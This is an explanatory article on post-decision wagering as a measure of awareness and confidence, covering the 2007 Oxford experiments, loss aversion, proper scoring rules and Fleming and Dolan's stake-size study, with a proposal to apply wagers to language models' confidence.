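# Post-decision wagering and loss aversion in measuring the confidence of language models

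## What is a post-decision wager, and why was it used to measure awareness?

A post-decision wager is a bet on an answer that the bettor has already given. For example, a person looks at a screen, says whether a faint pattern appeared on it, and then bets a small or large sum that the answer was right. Experimenters treat a larger bet as a sign of greater confidence. Psychologists have used such bets with young children, monkeys and adults, and in 2007 a group at Oxford proposed them as a measure of conscious awareness. Researchers have since applied the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can give a wrong answer in the same assured tone as a right one. A known weakness of the method is that people who hate losing money bet less than their confidence warrants, so experimenters can't tell from a small bet alone whether the person was unsure or disliked losing.

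### One trial and its four outcomes

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, describes a trial in three steps. The bettor makes a first-order decision, which is the answer or judgement she will bet on, such as "yes, there was a pattern". She then chooses a stake, the money or points she puts at risk. Most experiments offer two stakes, such as 50p and £1. Finally, the experimenter checks the decision, and the bettor gains the amount staked if she was correct or loses that amount if she was wrong.

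Two kinds of decision and two stakes make four possible outcomes, which Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, label as follows:

| First-order decision | High stake | Low stake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hit | Miss |
| Wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The labels come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer tells a signal from background noise. In its ordinary use a hit is a report of a signal that really occurred. For wagers, the thing to detect is the bettor's own correctness, so a hit is a high stake on a correct decision. A miss still wins money, only less than the bettor could have had. Two rates summarise the table:

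- hit rate = high stakes on correct decisions ÷ all correct decisions
- false-alarm rate = high stakes on wrong decisions ÷ all wrong decisions

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. Someone who bets high on every trial scores 100% on both, and her bets don't indicate which answers are right.

### Accuracy, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions with 70% accuracy. For each answer, they also state the probability that it is right.

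Anna says 70% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match her share of correct answers. But her confidence is useless for finding her 30 errors, because she gives the same number for all 100 answers. Ben says 99% for 60 of his answers, of which 54 are correct, and 80% for the other 40, of which 16 are correct. He is badly calibrated, since the true shares are 90% and 40%, but he is far better than Anna at telling his correct answers from his errors, an ability called metacognitive sensitivity. If Ben stakes high whenever he says 99%, he does so on 54 of his 70 correct answers, a hit rate of 77%, and on 6 of his 30 errors, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

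Fleming and Dolan compute sensitivity from the two rates as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. Ben's d′ is about 1.6. A bettor whose stakes have no relation to her accuracy scores zero.

Now add Cora, who also gets 70 right but stakes high on only 29 answers, 28 of them correct. Her hit rate is 40% and her false-alarm rate 3%, and her d′ again comes to about 1.6. Cora separates her right answers from her wrong ones as well as Ben does. She differs in her wagering criterion, the level of confidence that she requires before choosing the high stake. An experimenter who looked at hit rates alone, 40% against 77%, would wrongly conclude that she had less insight into her own performance. (The formula treats confidence after right and after wrong answers as two normal curves of equal width. Real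 confidence can depart from that, so d′ removes the effect of the criterion only approximately.)

Calibration is harder to measure with wagers, because converting a "high" wager into a probability requires assumptions about the payoff and about what the bettor wants.

### Loss aversion and risk aversion

One possible reason for Cora's caution is loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. λ is the ratio of the loss's weight to the gain's. With λ = 2, losing £1 matters as much as winning £2, and λ = 1 means no loss aversion. A person with λ = 2 will turn down a coin flip that wins or loses £1, even though they would break even on average.

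Risk aversion is broader than loss aversion. It means preferring a surer option to a gamble of equal or higher expected value, for any reason. Someone who takes £45 for certain over an even chance of £100 or nothing is risk-averse, even though neither option could require her to pay anything. She may value the second £50 less than the first. Loss aversion is one of several causes of risk aversion, and it applies when the bettor sees an outcome as a loss.

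Experiments do not always separate loss aversion from risk aversion. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, asked students what they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a single £10 prize. A ticket is worth £1 on average, and the researchers took lower offers as a sign of risk aversion. But a low offer could come from fear of losing the ticket money or from a general dislike of uncertainty, and the price alone does not show which. A low stake on one's own answer could come from either of these, or from doubt about the answer.

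### The three experiments of 2007

In January 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that wagers measure awareness directly and objectively. This claim was new, although researchers had already asked people to bet on their own answers. In 2001, as Persaud recounts, Ruffman and colleagues had three-year-olds predict where a story character would go and then wager counters, which the children later exchanged for stickers. The Oxford group reasoned that people want money, so a person who knows that a decision is correct will bet high on it. By this reasoning, someone who performs well above chance but doesn't bet high on the correct decisions does not know that those decisions are correct.

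GY, the subject of the first experiment, has blindsight. A childhood accident damaged his visual cortex, and he can often tell what is in the blind part of his visual field, though he insists that he sees nothing there and is guessing. The experimenters asked him whether a faint grating was present. He then staked either £1 or half that amount, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. He was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Yet he chose the high stake on only 48% of his correct trials, as Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness*. When he was consciously aware of the stimulus, he did bet high. His low stakes cost him money. At 70% accuracy, staking £1 every time would earn £40 per 100 trials on average, while choosing the high stake at random on half of them would earn £30.

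The second experiment used an artificial grammar task with healthy volunteers. They memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR, learned afterwards that the strings followed a complicated set of rules, and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They bet about $2 or $4 on each judgement, according to Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet*. Dobbs and colleagues report that 81% of judgements were correct, and that volunteers bet the higher amount on 45% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones.

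The grammar results are less clear-cut than GY's. The hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, so the volunteers had some idea of when they were right. Going by the pooled percentages, about 86% of high-stake judgements were correct, against about 78% of low-stake ones. Dienes and Seth take accuracy well above 50% on low-stake judgements as evidence of knowledge that people did not know they had (they call this the guessing criterion). They take the higher accuracy on high-stake judgements as evidence of some conscious knowledge as well, because a person with none should show no relation between stake and accuracy (the zero-correlation criterion).

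For the third experiment, the group adapted the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards that win or lose money from four decks. Two decks pay off in the long run and two do not, and players learn which are which by drawing. In the Oxford version, they also placed a wager, worth about $20 or $40, on each chosen card before turning it over. Players came to favour the good decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from them before betting aggressively. In a variant, the experimenters paused the game every tenth trial to ask players everything they knew about it, and the lag between choosing well and betting well disappeared.

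That variant bore on a dispute about whether people choose well before they know why. Bechara and colleagues asked players open-ended questions and concluded that they do. Maia and McClelland asked more quantitative questions and concluded that players did know why. Persaud's explanation is that the questions themselves changed what players were aware of, which is an argument for measuring awareness without asking questions.

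### Why bets instead of reports

The group also objected to verbal reports because people asked for a confidence rating may underrate their confidence or withhold knowledge when nothing motivates them to reveal it. Betting cash gives them a motive. This objection appears in the opening of their paper, which Bownds (2007) reproduced in *Objective measurement of awareness*. Persaud adds that verbal reports can be misunderstood, since a rating of 8 out of 10 can mean different things to different people, and words such as "awareness" are even more ambiguous. A participant in a wagering experiment only has to understand how to place a bet, so the method can also be used with small children and animals.

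The argument from motivation is weaker than it looks, because a wager that gives people a reason to reveal what they know also exposes them to a loss. Persaud himself lists as one of the method's limitations that its results depend on how participants value the sums at stake.

Another problem is that the Oxford group judged GY's 48% to be no better than chance by comparing it with 50%, when an unaware bettor's hit rate need not be 50%. Guessing yields 50% on a yes-or-no judgement if each answer is right half the time, but a timid bettor with no awareness might stake high on a tenth of trials and a reckless one on nine tenths. Fleming and Dolan object on similar grounds, having found that changing the size of the high stake is enough to shift this percentage.

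Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's behaviour using the same sensory evidence for the yes-or-no decision and for the stake. Persaud replies that wagering requires no assumption about which evidence informs the stake. If GY used the same evidence for both, he used it well for the decision but poorly for the stake, and Persaud finds this hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. But a strict wagering criterion would also explain it, as Cora's bets illustrate.

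### Seth's objection

In *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008), Anil Seth of the University of Sussex disputed the claim that wagering measures awareness directly. A bettor chooses a stake by judging whether her own decision was right, whereas sensory consciousness is the experience of the stimulus itself. A person might dimly experience a grating, for example, yet have no confidence in the answer she based on it.

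Seth, Dienes and colleagues (2008) explain in *Measuring consciousness* that whether that gap matters depends on one's theory of consciousness. Higher-order thought theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it. On these theories, the lack of a judgement about one's own state is good evidence of a lack of awareness. On other theories, GY could have had some visual experience even though he bet indifferently. Seth and colleagues add that people might learn to bet well unconsciously while still believing that they are guessing, and that risk aversion can bias a wager. In their view, a wager is no more objective than a confidence rating, since both rest on the same kind of judgement.

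Persaud, McLeod and Cowey replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008), subtitled "experiments show what post-decision wagering measures". Persaud later took a similarly empirical view, arguing that different ways of betting may give different answers, so researchers must test which methods are useful. Experiments can establish whether wagers agree with other measures, but when they disagree, somebody still has to decide which one to believe. Seth and colleagues mention such a case from their own unpublished work, in which people reported awareness but wagered indiscriminately. Seth has the stronger argument on the narrow point about directness.

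### From awareness to the confidence of language models

Seth's conclusion supports using wagers to measure confidence. If a wager expresses a judgement about one's own decision, it does that, and researchers don't need to settle the question of experience.

Researchers already had two other measures of a language model's confidence. Verbal confidence is the level that the model states in words or numbers when asked, such as "fairly sure" or "95%". Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer as it produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If a question has four options and the model assigns 0.6 to B, its token-probability confidence in B is 60%. Longer answers are harder to measure this way because the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same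 claim, so a low probability for one sentence may only reflect the choice of words.

A stake adds a choice to a model's token probability and stated confidence. For example, a model might answer B with a token probability of 60%, state that it is 95% confident, and then stake 3 points out of a possible 10. A researcher can compare all three figures with one another and, over many questions, with the share of answers that are correct. A model's choice to abstain from answering, usually for a fixed payoff, can also depend on its confidence, but it leaves no answer to score. Bets on football matches or lotteries don't involve an answer of the model's own, so they are of little use for measuring its ability to recognise its errors.

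Persaud's argument for betting based on miscommunication also applies to language models, because a prompt can set out the rules of a bet without using the word "confidence". Persaud's other argument, about motivation, is doubtful for models. GY could take his winnings home, whereas a model that wins points in a prompt receives nothing unless its developers have tied those points to a reward in training. The model's stake is also generated text, like the stated 95%, and the wording of the prompt can influence both.

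## When does a stake reveal how confident the bettor is?

To work back from a stake to a probability, an experimenter has to assume something about what the bettor wants. The simplest assumption is that she wants the highest average winnings. Suppose that a bet wins G points if her answer is correct and loses L points if it is wrong. If she thinks the answer is correct with probability p, she expects to gain pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

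p > L/(G + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence. A bet that wins 10 points and loses 30 breaks even at 30/40, or 75%. A bet with equal gain and loss breaks even at 50%.

A loss-averse bettor multiplies the loss by λ, so her break-even confidence is

λL/(G + λL).

When gain and loss are equal, this simplifies to λ/(1 + λ), which is 69% for λ = 2.25. (Fleming and Dolan estimated values of λ from 1.94 to 4.53 for their participants.) Someone who is 65% sure of her answer will therefore turn down an even bet, and an experimenter who assumes λ = 1 will wrongly infer that she puts her chances below 50%.

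The same formula covers a choice between two stakes if G is the extra gain from the high stake and L the extra loss. With stakes of 50p and £1, G and L are both 50p, so break-even confidence is again 50%, or 69% with λ = 2.25. Raising the high stake to £10 makes G and L both £9.50 and changes neither percentage. A fixed λ therefore can't explain why people bet more cautiously as the high stake grows. In Fleming and Dolan's model, the value of money can also be a nonlinear function of the amount.

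### Why always betting high was a sound strategy

In the Oxford experiments of 2007, a correct answer won as much as a wrong answer lost at the same stake. Dobbs and colleagues describe the best strategy as betting high whenever one is not merely guessing. But a bettor who is guessing gains nothing on average by betting low. On a yes-or-no question, her confidence in her own answer should never be below 50%, because she could have given the other answer. At exactly 50%, both stakes earn nothing on average, and at any higher confidence the high stake earns more.

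Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris pointed out in 2008 that a participant could maximise her expected winnings by betting high on every trial, whatever she was aware of. Her stakes would then carry no information about her awareness.

Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, qualify this argument using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by revealing what they know. They note that a participant who bets high when aware and low when she has no clue earns as much on average as one who always bets high. This holds only if "no clue" means a confidence of exactly 50%. A bettor with a faint hunch, at 52%, would earn more on average by betting high.

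Ferraioli and colleagues also prove that the original wager separates awareness from unawareness only if the bettor is rational and risk-neutral and has no expectations about the next trial. A bettor with λ = 2.25 bets low at any confidence from a pure guess up to 69%. A bettor who gives losses less weight than gains bets high even on a pure guess. Someone who expects a grating after a run of blank screens may bet high on "yes" without having seen anything.

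These conditions weaken the Oxford group's main inference in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, that low bets on correct decisions show a lack of awareness. A loss-averse bettor who is 65% sure may bet low even though she knows she is probably right.

Experimenters can give people a reason to bet low by making the payoff asymmetric. Suppose the low stake wins or loses 50p, while the high stake wins £1 or loses £3. Choosing high adds 50p to the gain and £2.50 to the loss, so break-even confidence is 2.50/3.00, or 83%. Someone who is 70% sure now does better with the low stake. With loss aversion of λ = 2.25, however, the threshold rises to 92%, so the experimenter still needs to know λ to interpret the choice. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, the experimenters instead tried to counter loss aversion by telling participants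 that they could bet high all the time but asking them not to bet low all the time. This may make people bolder, but it also permits always betting high, the strategy that Clifford and colleagues had criticised.

### Stakes from 1 to 10

A wider range of stakes looks as if it should reveal more. Suppose a bettor can stake any whole number of points from 1 to 10, and wins or loses that number. Her expected score for a stake of s is

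ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

If p is above 0.5, each additional point staked raises the expected score by the same amount, so the best stake is 10. If p is below 0.5, the best stake is 1. At 55% confidence, staking 10 earns one point on average and staking 5 earns half a point. At 95%, staking 10 earns nine points on average. A bettor who maximises her expected score therefore stakes 10 at both levels of confidence, and the experimenter can't tell from the stake which level she has.

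Suppose again that a language model gives its answer a token probability of 60%, states that it is 95% confident, and stakes 3 points. Under this payoff, the best stake is 10 at either level of confidence. Loss aversion doesn't explain the 3 either, because the bettor's weighted score, [p − λ(1 − p)]s, is still linear in s. With λ = 2.25, the bettor switches from staking 1 to staking 10 at 69% rather than 50%, but still has no reason to stake an amount in between.

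An intermediate stake must come from something else. The bettor may value each further point less than the last, or may be protecting a running total. It may also treat 1 to 10 as a rating scale and stake 3 to express "not very sure". Such a rating could track confidence well, but not because of the payoff. The experimenter would also have to compare stakes with accuracy over many questions before converting a 3 into a probability.

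People roughly follow thresholds when the odds are plain. In *The influences and neural correlates of past and present during gambling*, participants saw their own card and bet $5 or $20 that it would beat the computer's. They were betting on cards rather than on their own answers, but the results show how people bet under a linear payoff. They bet high on 5% of trials with a 2, 9% with a 4, 92% with an 8 and 93% with a 10. With a 6, when both bets had the same expected reward, they bet high 38% of the time, whereas a strict threshold of 69% would have produced no high bets.

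### A bettor who protects a bankroll

Bettors whose winnings carry over have a reason to choose intermediate stakes. Someone who is 80% sure each time and stakes her whole bankroll on each of ten bets has only an 11% chance of not going broke. A common way to model a more prudent bettor is to assume that she maximises the average logarithm of her bankroll, which makes it grow fastest in the long run.

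If she stakes a fraction f at even odds, a win multiplies her bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. She therefore chooses f to maximise

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the best f, the gain from staking slightly more equals the loss, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. A bettor who is 60% sure stakes 20% of her bankroll, one who is 80% sure stakes 60%, and one who is 50% sure or less stakes nothing.

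The formula p = (1 + f)/2 recovers a bettor's probability from the fraction f of her bankroll that she stakes, but only if she follows the Kelly rule. Suppose a bettor stakes 6 of her 10 points. If she follows the Kelly rule, she is 80% sure. If she uses the points as a rating scale, she may mean 60%. If she maximises expected points, she would stake 6 only at 50%, where every stake has the same expected value. The Kelly bettor is risk-averse but not loss-averse. She turns down larger bets with a higher expected value because she values each further point less.

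### A wager whose best size is the probability

The experimenter can also choose a payoff under which the best stake equals p even for someone who simply maximises her expected score. Let the bettor choose a number w between 0 and 1. She wins 2w − w² if she is correct and loses w² if she is wrong. Her expected score is

p(2w − w²) − (1 − p)w² = 2pw − w²,

which is highest at w = p.

This works because the break-even confidence rises with the stake. Each small increase in w is an extra bet. At a stake of w, the next increase adds to the gain in proportion to 2 − 2w and to the loss in proportion to 2w, so it breaks even at a confidence of w. The bettor therefore keeps raising her stake until w reaches her confidence, p. In the linear bet, every increase breaks even at 50%, so she makes either all of them or none.

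A payoff is a proper scoring rule if a bettor who maximises her expected score does best by reporting her true probability. This payoff is a quadratic scoring rule because the penalty for a misreport grows with the square of the error, so the penalty is small near the truth. At p = 0.8, an honest stake earns 0.64 on average and a stake of 0.7 earns 0.63.

With loss aversion, the bettor maximises p(2w − w²) − λ(1 − p)w² instead, and her best stake is

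w = p/(p + λ(1 − p)).

For p = 0.8 and λ = 2.25, this gives 0.8/1.25, or 0.64. Loss aversion here has exactly the same effect as lower confidence. The odds that she is right are 4 to 1, but weighting losses by 2.25 changes them to 4 to 2.25, the same odds as for someone with no loss aversion who is 64% sure. The table compares the best stakes under the three payoffs.

| Confidence p | Linear bet, 1 to 10 points | Kelly rule, share of bankroll | Quadratic wager, λ = 1 | Quadratic wager, λ = 2.25 |
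|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | 0% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 10 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 10 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The loss-averse column still rises with p. If λ stays the same from trial to trial, the stakes rank answers in order of confidence, so an experimenter can use them to measure metacognitive sensitivity, but not calibration, because a perfectly calibrated bettor with λ = 2.25 will look underconfident.

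An experimenter who knows λ can cancel the bettor's extra weight on losses by multiplying the winnings by λ. Ferraioli and colleagues make the same correction to a proper rule of their own. They also prove that no such rule can separate a guess from real confidence for every unknown λ. For example, a bettor who is 80% sure and has λ = 4 has weighted odds of 4 to 4, so she treats a bet on her answer just as someone with λ = 1 treats a coin flip.

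They do offer a rule under which no other report is better for the bettor than an honest one, whatever her λ. The bettor reports a probability that the signal occurred, then wins or loses a fixed sum depending on whether her report was on the correct side of 50%. But if she is 80% sure, reporting 51% earns her as much as reporting 80%, so she has no incentive to give the true figure.

### Adding one point to both outcomes

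An experimenter might try to avoid loss aversion by adding one point to both outcomes of the quadratic wager, so that neither is ever negative. The bettor then receives 1 + 2w − w² if she is correct and 1 − w² if she is wrong. This raises her expected score by one point at every stake, so a bettor who maximises expected score still stakes p.

For a loss-averse bettor, the effect depends on her reference point, the amount she counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Suppose p = 0.8 and λ = 2.25. If her reference point is zero, both outcomes are gains, so λ never applies and she stakes 0.8. If she regards the extra point as already hers, her reference point is one. A wrong answer takes part of that point away, so she stakes 0.64, as before.

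If she instead counts from half a point, she will stake 0.71, the most she can stake and still have half a point after a wrong answer. Anyone between 71% and 84% sure would choose the same stake. The experimenter sees only the stakes. If they change after the extra point, the bettor may be loss-averse and counting from somewhere below one. If they don't change, she may not be loss-averse, or she may be loss-averse and counting from one.

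### Paying in chances of a prize

The impossibility proof by Ferraioli and colleagues allows only two outcomes for each report, one for each state of the signal. Adding a random draw to the payment opens another route. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, also known as probability matching, has four steps:

1. The bettor answers the question and reports a probability q that she is right.
2. The experimenter draws a random number y between 0 and 100%.
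3. If y is below q, the bettor wins a prize if her answer is correct.
4. If y is above q, she plays a lottery that wins the same prize with probability y.

Suppose she is 80% sure. If she reports 60% and the draw is 70%, she plays a lottery with a 70% chance when her answer would have given her 80%. If she reports 95% and the draw is 90%, she has to rely on her answer and misses a lottery with a 90% chance. Only a report of 80% avoids both mistakes. Loss aversion doesn't matter, because her answer and the lottery both lead to either the prize or no prize, so she prefers the option more likely to win the prize, however much she dislikes missing it.

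The binarized scoring rule also pays in chances of a prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes it as the state of the art in economics experiments. Someone who reports probability q for an event wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. When the true probability is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% instead changes those chances to 91% and 51%, which lowers the overall chance to 83%.

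Experimenters can apply the rule without showing participants the formula. They draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the participant wins if her report is higher than the smaller number. If the event doesn't happen, she wins if her report is lower than the larger number.

Paying for accurate confidence reports can also change the answer. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, give the example of a person who is unsure which answer to a multiple-choice question is right but knows that one of them is wrong. Suppose her best guess has a 40% chance of being right and the binarized rule rewards her confidence report. If she gives her best guess and honestly reports 40%, she has a 76% chance of winning the prize. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong and reports 0%, she is certain to win it. Unless the experimenter also pays enough for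 correct answers, she does best by picking the answer she knows is wrong.

Probability matching does not have this flaw. If she reports honestly, her average chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2, which is 58% for her best guess and 50% for the answer she knows to be wrong. The quadratic wager also avoids the flaw, since an honest bettor expects to earn p². Pęski and Stewart show that no payment can avoid this kind of distortion for some questions about confidence, such as how likely a person's test score is to exceed a fixed cutoff.

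### Do people respond to these rules as the theory predicts?

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized rule by telling undergraduates in Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn had been selected over a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asking them to report that chance. They counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false. Groups of about 60 students each went through ten rounds. The researchers told every group that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but told some groups more than others about how the payment worked.

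| What participants learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% |
| The exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without the chances | 24.5% |
| Only that accurate reports give the best chance | 21.7% |

Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the share of false reports. In another group, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

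The errors tended towards 50%. When the true chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, participants who saw the exact chances moved their reports in that direction on 28.3% of occasions, compared with 5.8% among those who knew only that accuracy paid. Earlier researchers had blamed risk aversion for this kind of caution, but risk aversion should not affect reports under the binarized rule, and participants' risk attitudes did not predict their false reports.

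Danz and colleagues point to two features of the payment. Changing a report from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. The change also looks like insurance, because it lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the likely urn was selected and raises it by 15 if the other one was. A report of 50% guarantees a 75% chance, and some participants wrote afterwards that they had chosen it for this reason. The calculator reduced the errors without eliminating them, so poor arithmetic explains only part of them.

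The team then removed the question about beliefs. They gave 162 people the list of paired chances, told them how likely each half of the pair was to count, and asked them to pick a pair. Most did not pick the one with the best overall chance of winning, and many chose pairs whose two chances were closer together. This suggests that the payoffs, not the wording of the question, caused the errors.

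The urn results are limited as evidence about confidence because repeating a probability shown on a screen is much easier than judging one's own answers. The team also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, which is closer to a post-decision wager. Participants added numbers and then reported how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Among participants who did not see the exact incentives, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. The gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, among those who saw the incentives, so an experimenter who had only their reports would have missed a real difference in confidence.

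Other elicitation rules can also lead to false reports. Danz and colleagues found that revealing the incentives of a quadratic scoring rule raised the share of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, and attributes the increase to participants misunderstanding the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such tests, concludes that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

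Hiding the incentives gave the most accurate reports in the urn experiment, but honesty then depends on people trusting the experimenter's word rather than on the payoff. Danz and colleagues suggest instead asking for less precision, such as whether a probability is above or below a fixed cutoff, with a larger penalty for choosing the wrong side. A choice between a high and a low stake can work this way if the experimenter deliberately sets its break-even confidence, though loss aversion will still move the cutoff.

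## How does loss aversion distort human wagers?

A bettor who is only guessing breaks even on average whether she stakes 50p or £1. In *Awareness, loss aversion, and post-decision wagering* (2008), Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher asked why she would then choose 50p. According to Persaud, they attributed the choice to loss aversion.

This answer complicates matters for the Oxford group, whose method relies on unaware people betting low. Loss aversion gives them a reason to do so that average winnings do not. But it may also lead people to bet low when they are aware, according to Ferraioli and colleagues' summary of Schurger and Sher's objection. Schurger and Sher suggested replacing the two stakes with a choice between a payout that depends on one's answer and one that depends on a coin flip.

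Two years later, Fleming and Dolan tested the objection by changing the sums at stake while keeping the task equally difficult.

### Words, non-words and stakes of up to £10

They recruited 13 people and briefly showed them strings of four letters. Some strings were words, and others were pronounceable non-words made by changing a vowel. Each string appeared in one of four places around the centre of the screen, and a masking pattern made it hard to read. Each participant said whether the string was a word and then staked a low or high sum on being right.

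The researchers first found how long a string had to stay on the screen for each participant to be right 79% of the time. They then showed strings for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time, which gave three levels of visibility. The low stake was always 50p. The high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10 and stayed the same within each block of trials. Over two days, each participant made 1,440 judgements and bets, an average of 120 for each combination of visibility and stake.

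Participants won the stake if they were right and lost it from a running total if they were wrong. Only one randomly chosen trial from each block counted towards their money, so the researchers could afford £10 stakes and participants still had a reason to take every trial seriously.

A bettor who maximises average winnings would treat all four high stakes alike. If people bet less often at £10 on strings they can see equally well, something other than confidence and average winnings must be affecting their bets.

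### From a glimpse of a word to a bet

Fleming and Dolan's model for predicting these bets begins with sensory evidence, represented as a single number that tends to be higher for words than for non-words. Some non-words still produce higher numbers than some words. The participant answers "word" if the number is above a midpoint and "non-word" if it is below.

The further the evidence is from the midpoint, the more likely the participant is to be correct. Evidence near the midpoint could have come from either kind of string, while evidence far to one side usually comes from the kind she names. A participant who is right 70% of the time overall has a 63% chance of being right when the evidence is half a standard deviation from the midpoint, and an 83% chance when it is one and a half standard deviations away.

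The researchers then converted money into subjective value using a utility function from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Winning a sum V adds Vʳ in subjective value, and losing it subtracts sVᵗ. Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so each extra pound matters less than the one before it. The multiplier s is the loss weight, which corresponds to λ.

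The participant then compares the stakes. If H is the high stake in pounds, choosing it instead of 50p adds Hʳ − 0.5ʳ to the value of a win and s(Hᵗ − 0.5ᵗ) to the cost of a loss. She bets high when her probability of being right is above

s(Hᵗ − 0.5ᵗ) / [(Hʳ − 0.5ʳ) + s(Hᵗ − 0.5ᵗ)].

This is the usual formula for break-even confidence, with subjective values in place of sums of money. It gives her wagering criterion. (The researchers express the criterion as a threshold on the likelihood of the evidence, which selects the same bets.)

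### Why the size of the stake matters in the model

If r and t are equal, raising the high stake increases the extra gain and the extra loss in the same proportion, and the formula reduces to s/(1 + s). With s = 2.74, the participants' average, break-even confidence is 73% at every stake.

The size of the stake matters only if utility curves differently for gains and losses. For example, if r = 0.7 and t = 0.8, utility changes more slowly with the amount won than with the amount lost. Losing 50p then weighs 2.6 times as much as winning 50p, but losing £10 weighs 3.4 times as much as winning £10. The table gives the break-even confidence under three versions of the utility function.

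| High stake | r = t, s = 2.74 | r = 0.7, t = 0.8, s = 2.74 | r = 0.7, t = 0.8, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 73% | 75% | 53% |
| £2 | 73% | 76% | 54% |
| £5 | 73% | 77% | 55% |
| £10 | 73% | 78% | 57% |

A fixed loss weight (λ) alone would make the bettor cautious at every stake, but her caution grows with the stake because the function also curves differently for gains and losses. Fleming and Dolan use "loss aversion" for both effects together.

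When the evidence is weak, many answers have a confidence close to the threshold, so even a rise in break-even confidence from 75% to 78% can noticeably reduce how often people stake high. In the model, a participant with 70% accuracy stakes high on 42% of her correct answers when the high stake is £1 and on 35% when it is £10.

### People saw equally well but bet less

As predicted, participants chose the high stake after fewer of their correct answers when that stake was larger or the strings were harder to see. Even with the most visible strings, they were significantly less willing to bet £10 than £1. But they distinguished words from non-words equally well at all four stakes.

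The researchers then fitted two versions of the model to each person's bets, one with the loss weight s and one with only the two exponents. The version with s fitted better by 73 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. The researchers take a difference of 3 as strong evidence.

Estimates of s ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. With the illustrative exponents and a high stake of £1, the participant with the lowest s would bet high once she was 68% sure, while the one with the highest would wait until she was 83% sure. This gap of about 15 percentage points is much larger than the three-point gap between the £1 and £10 stakes. Equally confident people will therefore bet differently even when the stakes are constant.

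### A stricter criterion or less insight?

The lower hit rates at larger stakes could reflect a stricter wagering criterion, lower metacognitive sensitivity or both. To separate the two, Fleming and Dolan calculated d′ for sensitivity and a second quantity for the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A higher c means a stricter criterion. When c is zero, a bettor stakes high on correct answers as often as she stakes low on wrong ones. Ben and Cora both have a d′ of about 1.6, but his c is about 0.05 and hers is just over 1.

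Larger stakes mainly made the criterion stricter. It also became stricter as the strings became harder to see. The printed degrees of freedom for these two effects appear to be swapped, so it is unclear which effect was larger. An experimenter can largely correct for such a shift by using d′ instead of the hit rate.

The criterion also depended on the answer. Participants bet high more readily after answering "word" (average c of −0.16) than after answering "non-word" (average c of 0.60). The model doesn't produce this difference because it treats evidence on both sides of the midpoint alike. The difference was about the same at every stake and visibility, so it doesn't explain why people bet less at £10.

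### The unexpected fall in sensitivity

At the lowest visibility, participants' wagering sensitivity (d′) also fell, from 0.91 when the high stake was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10. For someone with a neutral criterion, that would mean choosing the high stake on 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, instead of 68% and 32%. The wagers therefore separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Unlike a change in caution, this loss of information cannot be corrected by adjusting the criterion.

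The model implies that d′ should rise very slightly as the criterion becomes stricter, from 0.69 to 0.71 for the participant with 70% accuracy, so it did not predict the fall. Fleming and Dolan reasonably conclude that the fall is not a by-product of the criterion shift.

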